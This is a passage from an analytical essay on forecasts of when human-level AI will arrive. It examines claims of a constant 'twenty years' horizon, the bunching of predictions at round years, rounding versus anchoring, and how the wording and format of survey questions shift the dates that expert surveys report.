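Armstrong and Sotala also argued for constancy without dividing the data by date. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed because their dates had passed without human-level AI. Most of these came from before the "AI winter", the slump in interest and funding that Armstrong and Sotala placed in the 1980s and 1990s. They plotted the horizons of the failed predictions and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for all the predictions. They reasoned that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as those already proved wrong.

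Armstrong conceded in his post that modern experts might know more, and that AI might really be near this time. But he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed, unbiased people would make the same spread of forecasts as their biased predecessors.

AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample of old predictions because they include too many short forecasts. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had failed by 2010, but a thirty-year forecast made on the same day had not.

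In its example, forecasters in every decade divide their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. Suppose thirty people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten for each distance, and there is still no human-level AI at the end of 2010.

| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 10, failed | 10, failed | 10, failed |
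| 1990 | 10, failed | 10, failed | 10, still open |
| 2000 | 10, failed | 10, still open | 10, still open |
| Share of the 60 failures | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Share of all 90 predictions | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Although nobody's habits have changed, half of the failed predictions had a ten-year horizon, compared with a third of all predictions.

Now suppose a new group makes predictions in 2010, and the full set then matches the failures, as it seemed to in Armstrong and Sotala's graphs. The new group would need at least 90 people to bring the totals to 50%, 33% and 17%. If it had exactly 90, 60 of them would have to say ten years, 30 would have to say twenty, and nobody could say thirty. Armstrong and Sotala took a close match between the failures and the full set as a sign that nothing had changed, but here it would be a sign that forecasts had become much shorter.

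The distortion would be negligible if horizons were short compared with the time between predictions. If the groups in the example had spoken a hundred years apart, all the older forecasts' dates would have passed before the next group spoke. In the real data, the typical horizon and the typical gap between predictions are both around twenty years, so the distortion is large. For example, Armstrong's rule of taking the median expert gave Michie's poll a date of 2022. The poll could not count as a failure in 2012, so the comparison left out the largest body of early opinion.

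AI Impacts inferred that, if the graphs really match, older and newer predictions probably came from different distributions. It noted that this conflicts with its own comparison of predictions from before and after 2000, which found them similar. The conflict may not be real, because 15 failed predictions are too few to establish a match. In the worked example, the cumulative curves for failed predictions and for all predictions are at most 17 percentage points apart. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need a gap of about 38 points to detect a difference between the 15 failed predictions and the 80 others. Armstrong and Sotala could therefore have seen a similar match whether or not forecasters had changed their habits.

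### The missing decades

Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI in the collection that were made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain. Three forecasts are too few for any statistical method to show that the predicted distance held steady over those two decades.

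The silence also suggests that researchers had not been saying "twenty years" out of habit, since most of them stopped naming dates in public instead of repeating it. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers reminded their colleagues of the field's earlier overconfidence and warned them against promising too much again. Some researchers may have kept the same private expectation and been too embarrassed to state it, but a reluctance to repeat a failed forecast is still a response to evidence.

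The evidence for a constant distance therefore covers roughly the early 1990s to 2012. Taken together, the predictions published in that period are consistent with a constant distance of about thirty years, measured to end dates, but they are too few to exclude a change of ten years or more. Muehlhauser estimated by eye a slope of about 1 for the longer record, using largely the same predictions, with the same gap in the middle. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) similarly found weak evidence that people favour a distance of around twenty years and little evidence that a bias is the cause.

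Two decades are also too short to show what forecasters do after their dates pass, which would be the most revealing test. Few people who made predictions between the early 1990s and 2012 had seen their dates pass by the end of that period. Vinge, for example, said "within thirty years" in 1993, which gave him until 2023. Good's and Simon's dates passed in 1978 and 1980, but hardly anyone in the field published a new prediction at that time.

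## Do the named years bunch at round values?

Predicting human-level AI a constant number of years ahead is a separate habit from favoring certain calendar years. Demographers have a standard measure of preference for round values, called Whipple's index, because people who are unsure of their age often give one that ends in 0 or 5. They take the share of reported ages from 23 to 62 that end in 0 or 5, divide it by the 20% expected if people had no preference, and usually multiply the result by 100. A score of 100 means no preference, and 500 means that everybody gave a round age. The United Nations rates a census that scores below 105 as highly accurate.

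The same calculation works for predicted years. If 40 out of 100 forecasters name a year ending in 0 or 5, the score is 40% ÷ 20% × 100, or 200. For comparison, *Does survey mode matter?*, a study of agricultural surveys in India, found that 64% of reported harvest figures ended in 0 or 5, a score of 320.

The 20% baseline applies only to a range of years that covers whole cycles of five. Someone predicting in 2025 that AI will do something within four years, for example, cannot name a round year. Even with a suitable range, it helps to compare a round year with its neighbours.

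### A count from a public list

Nobody seems to have published such a count for predictions of human-level AI. The *Timeline of AI timelines* is small but gives a rough idea. Its column of predicted years contains 21 years, from forecasts made between 1950 and 2023. In the count below, a row with three years counts three times, and an open range counts at its limit, so "<2030" counts as 2030 and ">2041" as 2041.

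Ten of the 21 years (48%) end in 0 or 5, which gives a score of 238. The years 2030, 2040 and 2050 appear once each, and 2045 does not appear. Only 2000, 2026, 2059 and 2060 appear twice. Round years are therefore somewhat overrepresented in general, but the list does not cluster at any of the well-known ones.

If the 21 years were independent and forecasters had no preference for round years, ten or more round years would appear about one time in 250. But four of the years come from a single 2017 survey, and another six come from two people, Kurzweil and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The list also mixes 50% dates with 10% and 90% dates, and it includes Moravec's 2010, which was a claim about hardware. Six of the 12 years from individuals and four of the nine from surveys are round, so the excess appears in both kinds of source.

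### Round years and round waits

Some predictions fall on a round year only because the forecaster chose a round number of years ahead, as may have happened with Turing's 2000. For a prediction made in 2012, the final digit of the predicted year can show which number was rounded, because "twenty years" meant 2032 and "2030" was eighteen years away. The final digit cannot show this for a prediction made in a year ending in 0 or 5, because adding any multiple of five to such a year gives another round year.

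Three of the 21 forecasts in the list were made in years that are multiples of five: Turing's in 1950, and Simon's and Good's, which the list dates to 1965. Of the other 18, seven name a round year (39%, for a score of 194), and only two have a wait that is a multiple of five. We would expect between three and four of each by chance. The forecasters thus seem to have preferred round years to round waits, but seven or more round years out of 18 would occur by luck about one time in twenty even if the forecasts were independent.

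Karnofsky rounded both the time span and the year. In August 2021 he gave a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI "within 40 years (by 2060)", although 40 years from 2021 is 2061.

A simple count of predictions by year can be misleading, as predictions from 2025 show. The LessWrong user jessicata compiled a list of AI predictions made that year, sorted by the year they referred to, and noticed a significant cluster of people who expected very large effects by 2030. The table covers the 33 entries listed under 2028 to 2032, a range whose only round year is 2030. It separates forecasters who named a calendar year or period, such as "before 2030", from those who gave a number of years from the present. Ranges are listed under their later end, so "3-5 years" counts as 2030.

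| Year | All entries | Named a year or period | Gave a number of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2029 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2030 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 2031 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2032 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 19 | 14 |

The heap at 2030 has 16 entries, against three on either side, and a score of 242, but ten of the 16 forecasters said "five years" or gave a range ending in five years. The same words in 2026 would have meant 2031. Among forecasters who named a year or period, six of 19 entries fall on 2030, fewer than on 2028, and at least six would fall there by chance about one time in six. Many entries concern something other than human-level AI, such as electricity use or the cost of training a model, so the list is better evidence of how people express dates than of when they expect human-level AI.

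### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The best-known survey avoids this confusion between years and waits because it was taken in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the answers of 170 people from four groups, one of which was the most-cited AI scientists. All four groups were asked by what year human-level AI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Some survey questions supply round years, but this form let respondents select any single year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".

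| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI scientists | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited scientists attracted the most attention. Muehlhauser considered theirs the only survey up to 2016 that had chosen AI scientists by an objective criterion. Their medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. (AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for this group, but those are the combined figures, copied to the wrong row by mistake.) Only 29 of the hundred replied. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the others to answer, and the two who did gave earlier dates than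 the group's median. Two answers are too few to settle whether the scientists who didn't reply were more sceptical.

Before presenting their results, Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions tend to cluster at "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. The scientists' 50% date was further away than that, at 37 years from when they received the questionnaire in May 2013, and their 90% date was 57 years away. Those intervals look calculated, but the years they lead to, 2050 and 2070, are round.

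Of the 12 medians for the separate groups, seven end in 0 or 5. Most of these round years are later dates. Six of the eight medians for 50% and 90% are round, but only one of the four for 10% is. People may name nearby dates more precisely because a few years make a bigger difference to a short wait. Some may also have thought "ten years" and chosen 2022.

Medians can hide rounding too. When an even number of people answer, the median is halfway between the two middle answers. If those are 2045 and 2050, the median is 2047.5, which rounds to 2048. The philosophers' 2048 could have come about this way, and the Greek group's 2093 could be the midpoint of 2085 and 2100, rounded up.

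The individual answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey would settle the question. They put these on a companion website, but its results page now shows only a reference to the published paper. Muehlhauser listed an archived copy of the file in 2016, but nobody appears to have published a count of the final digits of the years in it. Kruel's interviews, from about the same time, offer a little support for bunching. His respondents answered in their own words, and their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, all round years, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

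### What a round answer means

Economists have studied rounding mostly in surveys that ask for the percentage chance of some event. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari define rounding as reporting one value whenever the true number lies in some interval. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest decade says 2050 whether she expects human-level AI in 2046 or 2054.

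Manski and Molinari suggested that people round either to simplify communication or to convey that their knowledge is partial. A forecaster who rounds only for simplicity has a more precise belief than she reports. But if she believes only that human-level AI will arrive around the middle of the century, she has no more precise year to report.

People can round a number they know exactly, simply because the round one is simpler. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms around human psychology, notes that people asked for the time tend to round it to the nearest five or fifteen minutes even when their digital watch shows the exact minute.

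A round number can also be a plain guess. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) discusses earlier research suggesting that some people who answer "50%" mean that they have no idea. An answer of "2050" to a question about AI could mean the same. Several of Müller and Bostrom's respondents admitted how little they knew. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from the survey, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer said he found it extremely hard to give informed answers that went beyond "mere guessing".

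These motives are hard to tell apart from the answers alone, so Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, asked people directly. In July 2024, respondents to the German central bank's household survey assigned probabilities to different rates of inflation, and those who had used multiples of five then gave their main reason. Of 2,174 households, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% had wanted to simplify their answer, only 14% said they had been uncertain, and 7% had wanted to save time.

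Households that rounded more were more uncertain, as measured separately by how widely they spread their probabilities. But those who said they had rounded because of uncertainty were no more uncertain than the other rounders. Dovern and Glas also cite research on professional forecasters in which rounding was associated with less uncertainty, possibly because those who relied on judgment were overconfident. So a round year is a poor guide to how unsure an AI scientist is. The households are also only loosely comparable to AI forecasters, because how much people round depends on what they are asked to report. Among the German households, 92% used only multiples of five for their probabilities, but 11% did so when they named a single inflation rate.

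Rounding also depends on the person. Giustinelli and colleagues analysed seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, and found that each person's rounding habits were fairly stable from one wave to the next. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. People with more education rounded less.

Because people's rounding habits are stable, a person's other answers can help us interpret a round one. Giustinelli and colleagues used those other answers to replace each answer with an interval. A forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2030, 2050 and 2100 probably rounds to decades, so her 2050 could mean anything from 2045 to 2055. If her years are 2027, 2050 and 2083, she probably means 2050.

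Treating round years as intervals makes some disagreements look less certain. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer was 2040 among participants at the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited scientists. If the median respondents in both groups had rounded to the nearest decade, their real beliefs could have been almost the same, at the end of 2044 and the start of 2045, or almost twenty years apart.

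### How rounding differs from anchoring

Rounding affects only how people state a belief, whereas anchoring affects the belief itself. Rounding to the nearest decade moves a date by at most five years, and it has little effect on the average because some dates move earlier and others later. A shared anchor can shift the average much more.

A forecast can be anchored to a round year without naming one. If a researcher started from 2050 and adjusted only as far as 2054, a count of final digits would classify her answer as precise. If her colleague calculated 2048 from a trend but reported 2050, he would add to the number of round answers even though nothing biased his estimate.

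A plain guess is harder to classify. Someone with no view might say "2050" because it is a convenient round year, which is not anchoring, or because everyone else says it, which is in effect adopting an anchor without adjusting it. We cannot tell which happened from the answer alone.

Experiments can separate the two effects by changing how people answer. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,805 people in Japan to estimate quantities such as the number of dots in a picture or the height of Mont Blanc. In each experiment, one group typed a number and six others marked a position on a scale. People who typed gave round numbers, such as multiples of 100 on a range from 0 to 1,000, for about half the questions. People who used a scale typically gave round numbers for one question or none.

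Three of the six scales had a pointer that started at zero and three had no starting point, but this made no difference to how often people gave round numbers. The bunching therefore came from stating a number. A forecaster who marked her date on an unlabelled line would probably also produce fewer round years, but the extra precision would not mean she knew more. If she had started from 2050 in her head, using the line would not remove that influence.

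Nobody seems to have run this comparison with dates for human-level AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public when there would be a 50% chance of an AI system with subjective experience. The median in both groups was 2050, the year that the most-cited scientists had given for human-level AI more than a decade earlier. An AI system could match people at work without having experiences, so the shared date could be a sign that people use 2050 as a default date for distant developments in AI. It could also be a coincidence, or the respondents could have expected the two developments to arrive together. Some detailed forecasting models have also given dates near 2050, so the year's popularity alone does not show that people chose it without evidence.

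### How a heap can hold a median still

Müller and Bostrom explained their combined median of 2040 by saying that half of the respondents gave an earlier year and half gave a later one. That cannot be right if many people answered exactly 2040. The median would then fall within a group of identical answers, and it would stay at 2040 until enough people switched from an earlier year to a later one, or the reverse.

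Suppose 101 forecasters each have a private date by which they think human-level AI is 50% likely. The dates are half a year apart and run from 2029 to 2079, so the middle one is 2054. Everyone reports the nearest decade, so anyone whose private date is at least 2045 but before 2055 says 2050. Before each new survey, they all move their private dates two years earlier. The median is the 51st answer in date order.

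| Survey | Middle private date | Say 2040 or earlier | Say 2050 | Say 2060 or later | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2054 | 32 | 20 | 49 | 2050 | 2054.3 |
| 2 | 2052 | 36 | 20 | 45 | 2050 | 2052.3 |
| 3 | 2050 | 40 | 20 | 41 | 2050 | 2050.3 |
| 4 | 2048 | 44 | 20 | 37 | 2050 | 2048.2 |
| 5 | 2046 | 48 | 20 | 33 | 2050 | 2046.2 |
| 6 | 2044 | 52 | 20 | 29 | 2040 | 2044.3 |

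Over the first five surveys, every forecaster's private date moves eight years earlier, but the median answer stays at 2050. Before the sixth, the private dates move another two years and the median drops to 2040, because four people's dates have crossed the point at which they answer 2040 instead of 2050. Someone who saw only the first five medians might wrongly conclude that the group was anchored on 2050, and someone who saw only the last two might look for a breakthrough that had changed everybody's mind.

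Guesses make the median even slower to respond. If twenty people who have no view and always say 2050 join the original 101 forecasters, the median is the 61st of 121 answers. It stays at 2050 until the middle private date among the original 101 has moved sixteen years earlier, to 2038.

The other columns show the change as it happens. The number of people who say 2040 or earlier rises by four in each survey, and the mean answer stays within about a third of a year of the middle private date. But the mean is rarely reliable in real surveys because very distant dates distort it, as they did for the most-cited scientists, whose 50% dates had a standard deviation of 110 years. The share of respondents who expect human-level AI before a fixed date also shows gradual change, and very distant dates don't distort it.

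Fitting curves is another way to reduce the effect of heaps. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers ask each person for several combinations of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. If they average them, the combined curve shifts slightly whenever anyone's answers change, so its 50% year can move even if the middle respondent's answer stays at a round value. The result depends partly on the type of curve they fit.

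Coarse answer options have the same effect as rounding, though usually a smaller one. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a write-up of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median date for AGI was 2035, but the author estimated that it would have been about 2034 if people could have chosen any year.

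## How much does the wording of the question decide the year?

An experiment is needed to tell whether a number already in a forecaster's head shaped her answer. If researchers ask similar people the same question in two ways and get different years, part of each answer comes from how the question was asked. AI Impacts has included such a test in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and has found that the format of the question can double the predicted wait.

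### A year or a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports the largest published survey round. In October 2023, the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For one question, participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The survey defined this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

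Each participant had an equal chance of getting either of two question formats and kept it throughout the survey. In the first, participants saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of such machines existing to reach each one. In the second, they saw three periods and estimated the chance that such machines would exist within each. The periods were 10, 20 and 50 years for most questions but 10, 20 and 40 for this one, because the team kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that the rounds would be comparable.

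The two formats measure the same belief. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 20 years should write "20 years" in the first and "50%" in the second. But the 875 people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years ahead, in 2040, and the 837 who gave probabilities put it 34 years ahead, in 2057. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap.

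Those two figures come from curves that the team fitted to the answers and then averaged. Adamczewski's reanalysis sets out the raw answers, which show the same doubling. Participants who gave years had median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities, while those who gave probabilities had median answers of 10%, 30% and 50% for the three waits. The table compares these medians, with straight-line estimates between them marked "about".

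| Years ahead | Chance, from people who gave years | Chance, from people who gave probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The median researcher said "twenty years" only when the question asked for a number of years. In the other format, the 50% point was forty years away.

The gap also appears for narrower questions, such as Adamczewski's example of when machines will be able to do the whole job of a shop salesperson. The median participant who gave probabilities saw a 50% chance by 2043, but only about 15% of those who gave years gave a later year for a 50% chance.

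*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect. The team, which included two of the researchers behind the 2016 survey, surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, most of them in late 2019, using the same two formats. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. After allowing for differences such as where respondents had studied, those who gave years had horizons 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities. At that rate, a researcher whose probabilities implied a wait of 40 years would say about 17 if asked for years instead.

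The question's format affected forecasts more than most differences between researchers did. When Zhang and colleagues put personal characteristics and features of the survey into one statistical model, only the format had a significant effect on the forecast horizon. In the 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor number of citations significantly affected the forecast, although respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others.

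AI Impacts ran one more round in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon". No comparison of the formats from that round seems to have come out.

### Why the formats differ

Some participants may have misread the probability question. The chance of an event within 20 years includes the chance that it happens in the first 10, but someone could take the boxes for 10, 20 and 40 years to mean three separate periods. Suppose a researcher believes the chance is 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 100% within 40. If she enters a chance for each period, she writes 20%, 30% and 50%. The analysts then record a 50% chance within 40 years, when she meant within 20 years.

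Some people do seem to have made this mistake. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. They also discarded answers that added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. An answer of 20%, 30% and 50% from someone who made no other errors would have stayed in the data. But misreading cannot explain the whole gap, because it does not affect the first box, which was for the chance within 10 years. People who gave probabilities put that chance at 10%, while people who gave years expected a 10% chance after only 5 years.

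Anchoring, or adjusting too little from a starting point, would explain every row of the table if the starting points were today's date and zero instead of "twenty years". Someone who has to name a year may start from the present, move forward until the date seems plausible, and stop too soon, which produces a short wait. Someone who has to give a probability may start from zero, because no such machine exists yet, and also stop too soon, which produces a low probability.

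Nobody seems to have tested that explanation on forecasts of AI, and asking for a probability does not always lead to later dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers guessed how other AI researchers had answered questions about machines with experiences. Those who guessed the year for a 50% chance gave a median of 2050, which was correct. Those who guessed the probability for 2034 gave a median of 50%, twice the true 25%, so here asking for a probability led to too early a date. However, guessing other people's opinions is different from making a forecast, and some who wrote "50%" may have meant that they had no idea.

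Whatever its cause, the effect may explain some of the twenty-year cluster, because people usually state predictions in the form that gives shorter waits. The survey's headline result, a 50% chance by 2047, or 24 years after the survey, comes from averaging the curves from both formats. The first format alone would have given 17 years, inside the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala made famous, while the second alone would have given 34. Most of the public predictions in their collection name a year or a number of years, as answers in the first format do. The same forecasters might have implied longer waits if they had given probabilities instead.

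### Every task or every job

The gap is even larger between two questions about what machines will be able to do. Some participants in the 2023 survey forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, and others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2047 for the first question (1,714 usable answers) and 2116 for the second (774). That is a gap of 69 years, and earlier rounds found even larger gaps of 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

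Psychologists use "framing effect" for different presentations of the same information, as one commenter on a forum post about AI surveys noted. The difference in answers is therefore a framing effect, and a huge one, if the two questions describe the same event. Otherwise, the researchers may simply have answered what they were asked.

The questions about tasks and occupations seem close to equivalent by definition. Both told people to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being eligible for a jury. If an occupation is a set of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines might even be able to do every occupation before they can do every task, because people do many tasks that nobody pays for. Grace and colleagues were therefore surprised that the forecasts for occupations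 were so much later, and wrote that they did not know why.

Researchers might still have thought of a job as more than its tasks. A surgeon has to decide what needs doing, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for a patient over several weeks. Someone who pictures "tasks" as short, well-defined exercises could sensibly expect machines to master them decades before they could replace a surgeon. But "every task", read literally, includes deciding what to do and handling unusual cases. If researchers gave different dates because the word "task" made them picture something narrower, the wording would still have moved the date.

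Another difference between the questions might matter. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who thought a war or an economic collapse was likely could reasonably give a later date for jobs. But they would have to think it very likely to account for the gap. By Adamczewski's calculation, the average forecast for jobs does not reach 20% until 2051, whereas the forecast for tasks reaches 50% in 2047. If the two events are the same and only a disruption could lower the chance from 50% to 20%, researchers would have to believe that a disruption severe enough to prevent automation had a 60% chance of happening by about mid-century, since 50% × (1 − 60%) = 20%. Nothing in the published results suggests that they believed this.

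The other difference was in the preceding questions. Before forecasting the automation of all jobs, participants forecast it for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and give a date for it. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. People who have just thought of the hardest case may give a later date for the whole set than people thinking about "every task" in general. That would be an effect of the questionnaire, but it wouldn't make the later date worse, because a forecast for all jobs should account for the hardest one.

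Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately by giving both questions the same instruction and randomizing whether the questions about particular jobs came first. Without that experiment, no one can say exactly how much of the 69-year gap each explanation accounts for. But the definitions are so similar that most of the gap probably comes from the wording and the earlier questions, and little from a real difference between the events.

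The gap is also much smaller for the 10% dates, which were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for jobs. For jobs, Adamczewski found that opinion about 2080 and 2100 split into two groups, one putting the chance near zero and the other near 100%. He found no such split for tasks. The 2116 date for jobs lies between the two groups, so it may not describe what a typical researcher thought.

The format matters for jobs as well. Participants who gave years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those who gave probabilities gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years. Across the four versions of what looks like one question, the typical answer for a 50% chance therefore ranges from 20 years to well beyond 50.

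The survey contains a third, indirect forecast. Participants estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they had worked in it, and the analysts extrapolated from that rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the forecast for tasks and far from the one for jobs. But at that point only half of the areas would have reached human level, and machines could not yet do everything, so the result does not settle which forecast is better.

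Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and jobs and got a 50% date of 2073, fifty years after the survey. He also found evidence that people had reported the tasks figure far more widely than the jobs figure. Readers who know only the tasks figure will think that AI researchers expect human-level AI in about twenty-five years, although the same survey also supports estimates of fifty years and of more than ninety.

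Grace and colleagues treat both gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If seemingly minor changes to a question move the answer this far, even the average of thousands of answers to one version is a poor guide to the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. But respondents may still be using some evidence. In 2023 the forecasts from both formats were fewer years away than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so something other than the format was affecting the answers.

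### Choosing from a menu

A questionnaire can create a cluster without influencing anyone's beliefs if it leaves out other answers. Michie's 1972 poll is an early example. AI Impacts noticed that it offered no option between 20 and 50 years. A computer scientist who expected a wait of 30 years would have been closest to the 20-year option, and one who expected 40 would have been closest to 50. The pooled answers would then have peaked at those two round numbers, even if people's actual expectations had been spread evenly between them.

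In the *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, members of the Effective Altruism Forum chose from 21 positions. Nineteen were years from 2026 to 2300, and the last two were "later" and "never". Thirteen of the 19 years end in 0 or 5, including every one after 2037. Years picked at random from the list would have scored 342 on Whipple's index of round-number preference. Anyone who expected human-level AI in the 2040s had to answer 2040, 2045 or 2050.

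The spacing of a menu can also suggest an answer. The poll's menu labelled 2050 as the middle of the range, with ten positions on either side, so people who clicked at random would have had a median of 2050. If they had drawn a year at random between 2026 and 2300, their median would have been about 2163. One participant, who said he had no idea how to choose a median date, tried this with a random number generator and got 2158, then 2083. Another commented that "25 years seems about right", which is almost exactly the middle of the menu. But the group's actual median for AGI was 2035, so most people did not just settle on the centre.

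Even when a question offers no menu of answers, its wording affects whether people give a round calendar year or a round number of years. Müller and Bostrom had people select calendar years, and two of their three combined medians were round years. AI Impacts has people write a number of years, and the medians for tasks in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2073. This suggests that people round whichever kind of number they are asked for, and that a preference for years like 2050 comes partly from forms that ask for a calendar year. However, the two surveys were a decade apart and had different participants, so the comparison is not controlled.

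Preset waits also refer to later years in each new survey. In 2022 "within 20 years" meant by 2042, and in 2023 it meant by 2043. If a researcher wrote "30%" beside it every time, without thinking about what had changed, their forecast would move one year later each year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has often preset calendar years instead. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk asked for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions about 2026, 2030 and 2040 put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers regular surveys about AI. Because of results from such questions, people read more often about AI in 2030 or 2040, although no forecaster picked those years.

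More recently, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel also named its own years, giving the date by which participants saw a 50% chance of an AI model that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and 2037 for the public.

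### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP also asked about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one. Experts may have given the moderate scenario about half the weight because they believed it was that likely, or because people are drawn to the middle option in a list.

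A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and empty a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less progress had no option to choose. The critic also thought calling this scenario "slow" would affect how people judged the other two scenarios.

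One of the survey's authors replied that participants were choosing the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered any slower future. He said the question was meant to explore the middle of the range rather than its extremes, and other questions covered more possibilities. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply explains how to interpret a vote for "slow", but not whether the label or the choice of scenarios influenced the votes. To find out, the Institute would have to give some participants a different set of scenarios.

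The blogger titotal identified a separate problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will vote "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. She could enter 100%, the most likely share of the vote, or 60%, the average share, and the form does not specify which. The Institute accepted the point and changed its report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of the panel's votes.

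### Showing people a number first

None of these comparisons directly tests whether a familiar number such as "twenty years" pulls forecasts towards it. A direct test would require showing people a random number before asking them for a date, much as Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking for estimates. No published experiment seems to have done this for the arrival date of human-level AI or any other technology.

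The closest evidence from research on AI is about the size of a risk, not a date. Grace and colleagues describe a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The examples may have acted as anchors, but the answer format also changed, so the study does not show how much each contributed. People may also be much easier to influence when they estimate tiny probabilities, which they rarely have to do, than when they estimate dates.

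The survey by Zhang and colleagues happened to show two groups different waits in the probability format, but comparing their answers provides almost no evidence about anchoring. Newly contacted researchers saw waits of 10, 20 and 50 years, while people who had already taken part in 2016 saw 10, 20 and 40. If the longest wait had been a strong anchor, the new group should have given later dates, but its 50% date was 2060, against 2076 for the returning group. However, the returning group had only 49 people, and they were also answering about a stricter definition, machines that can do every task.

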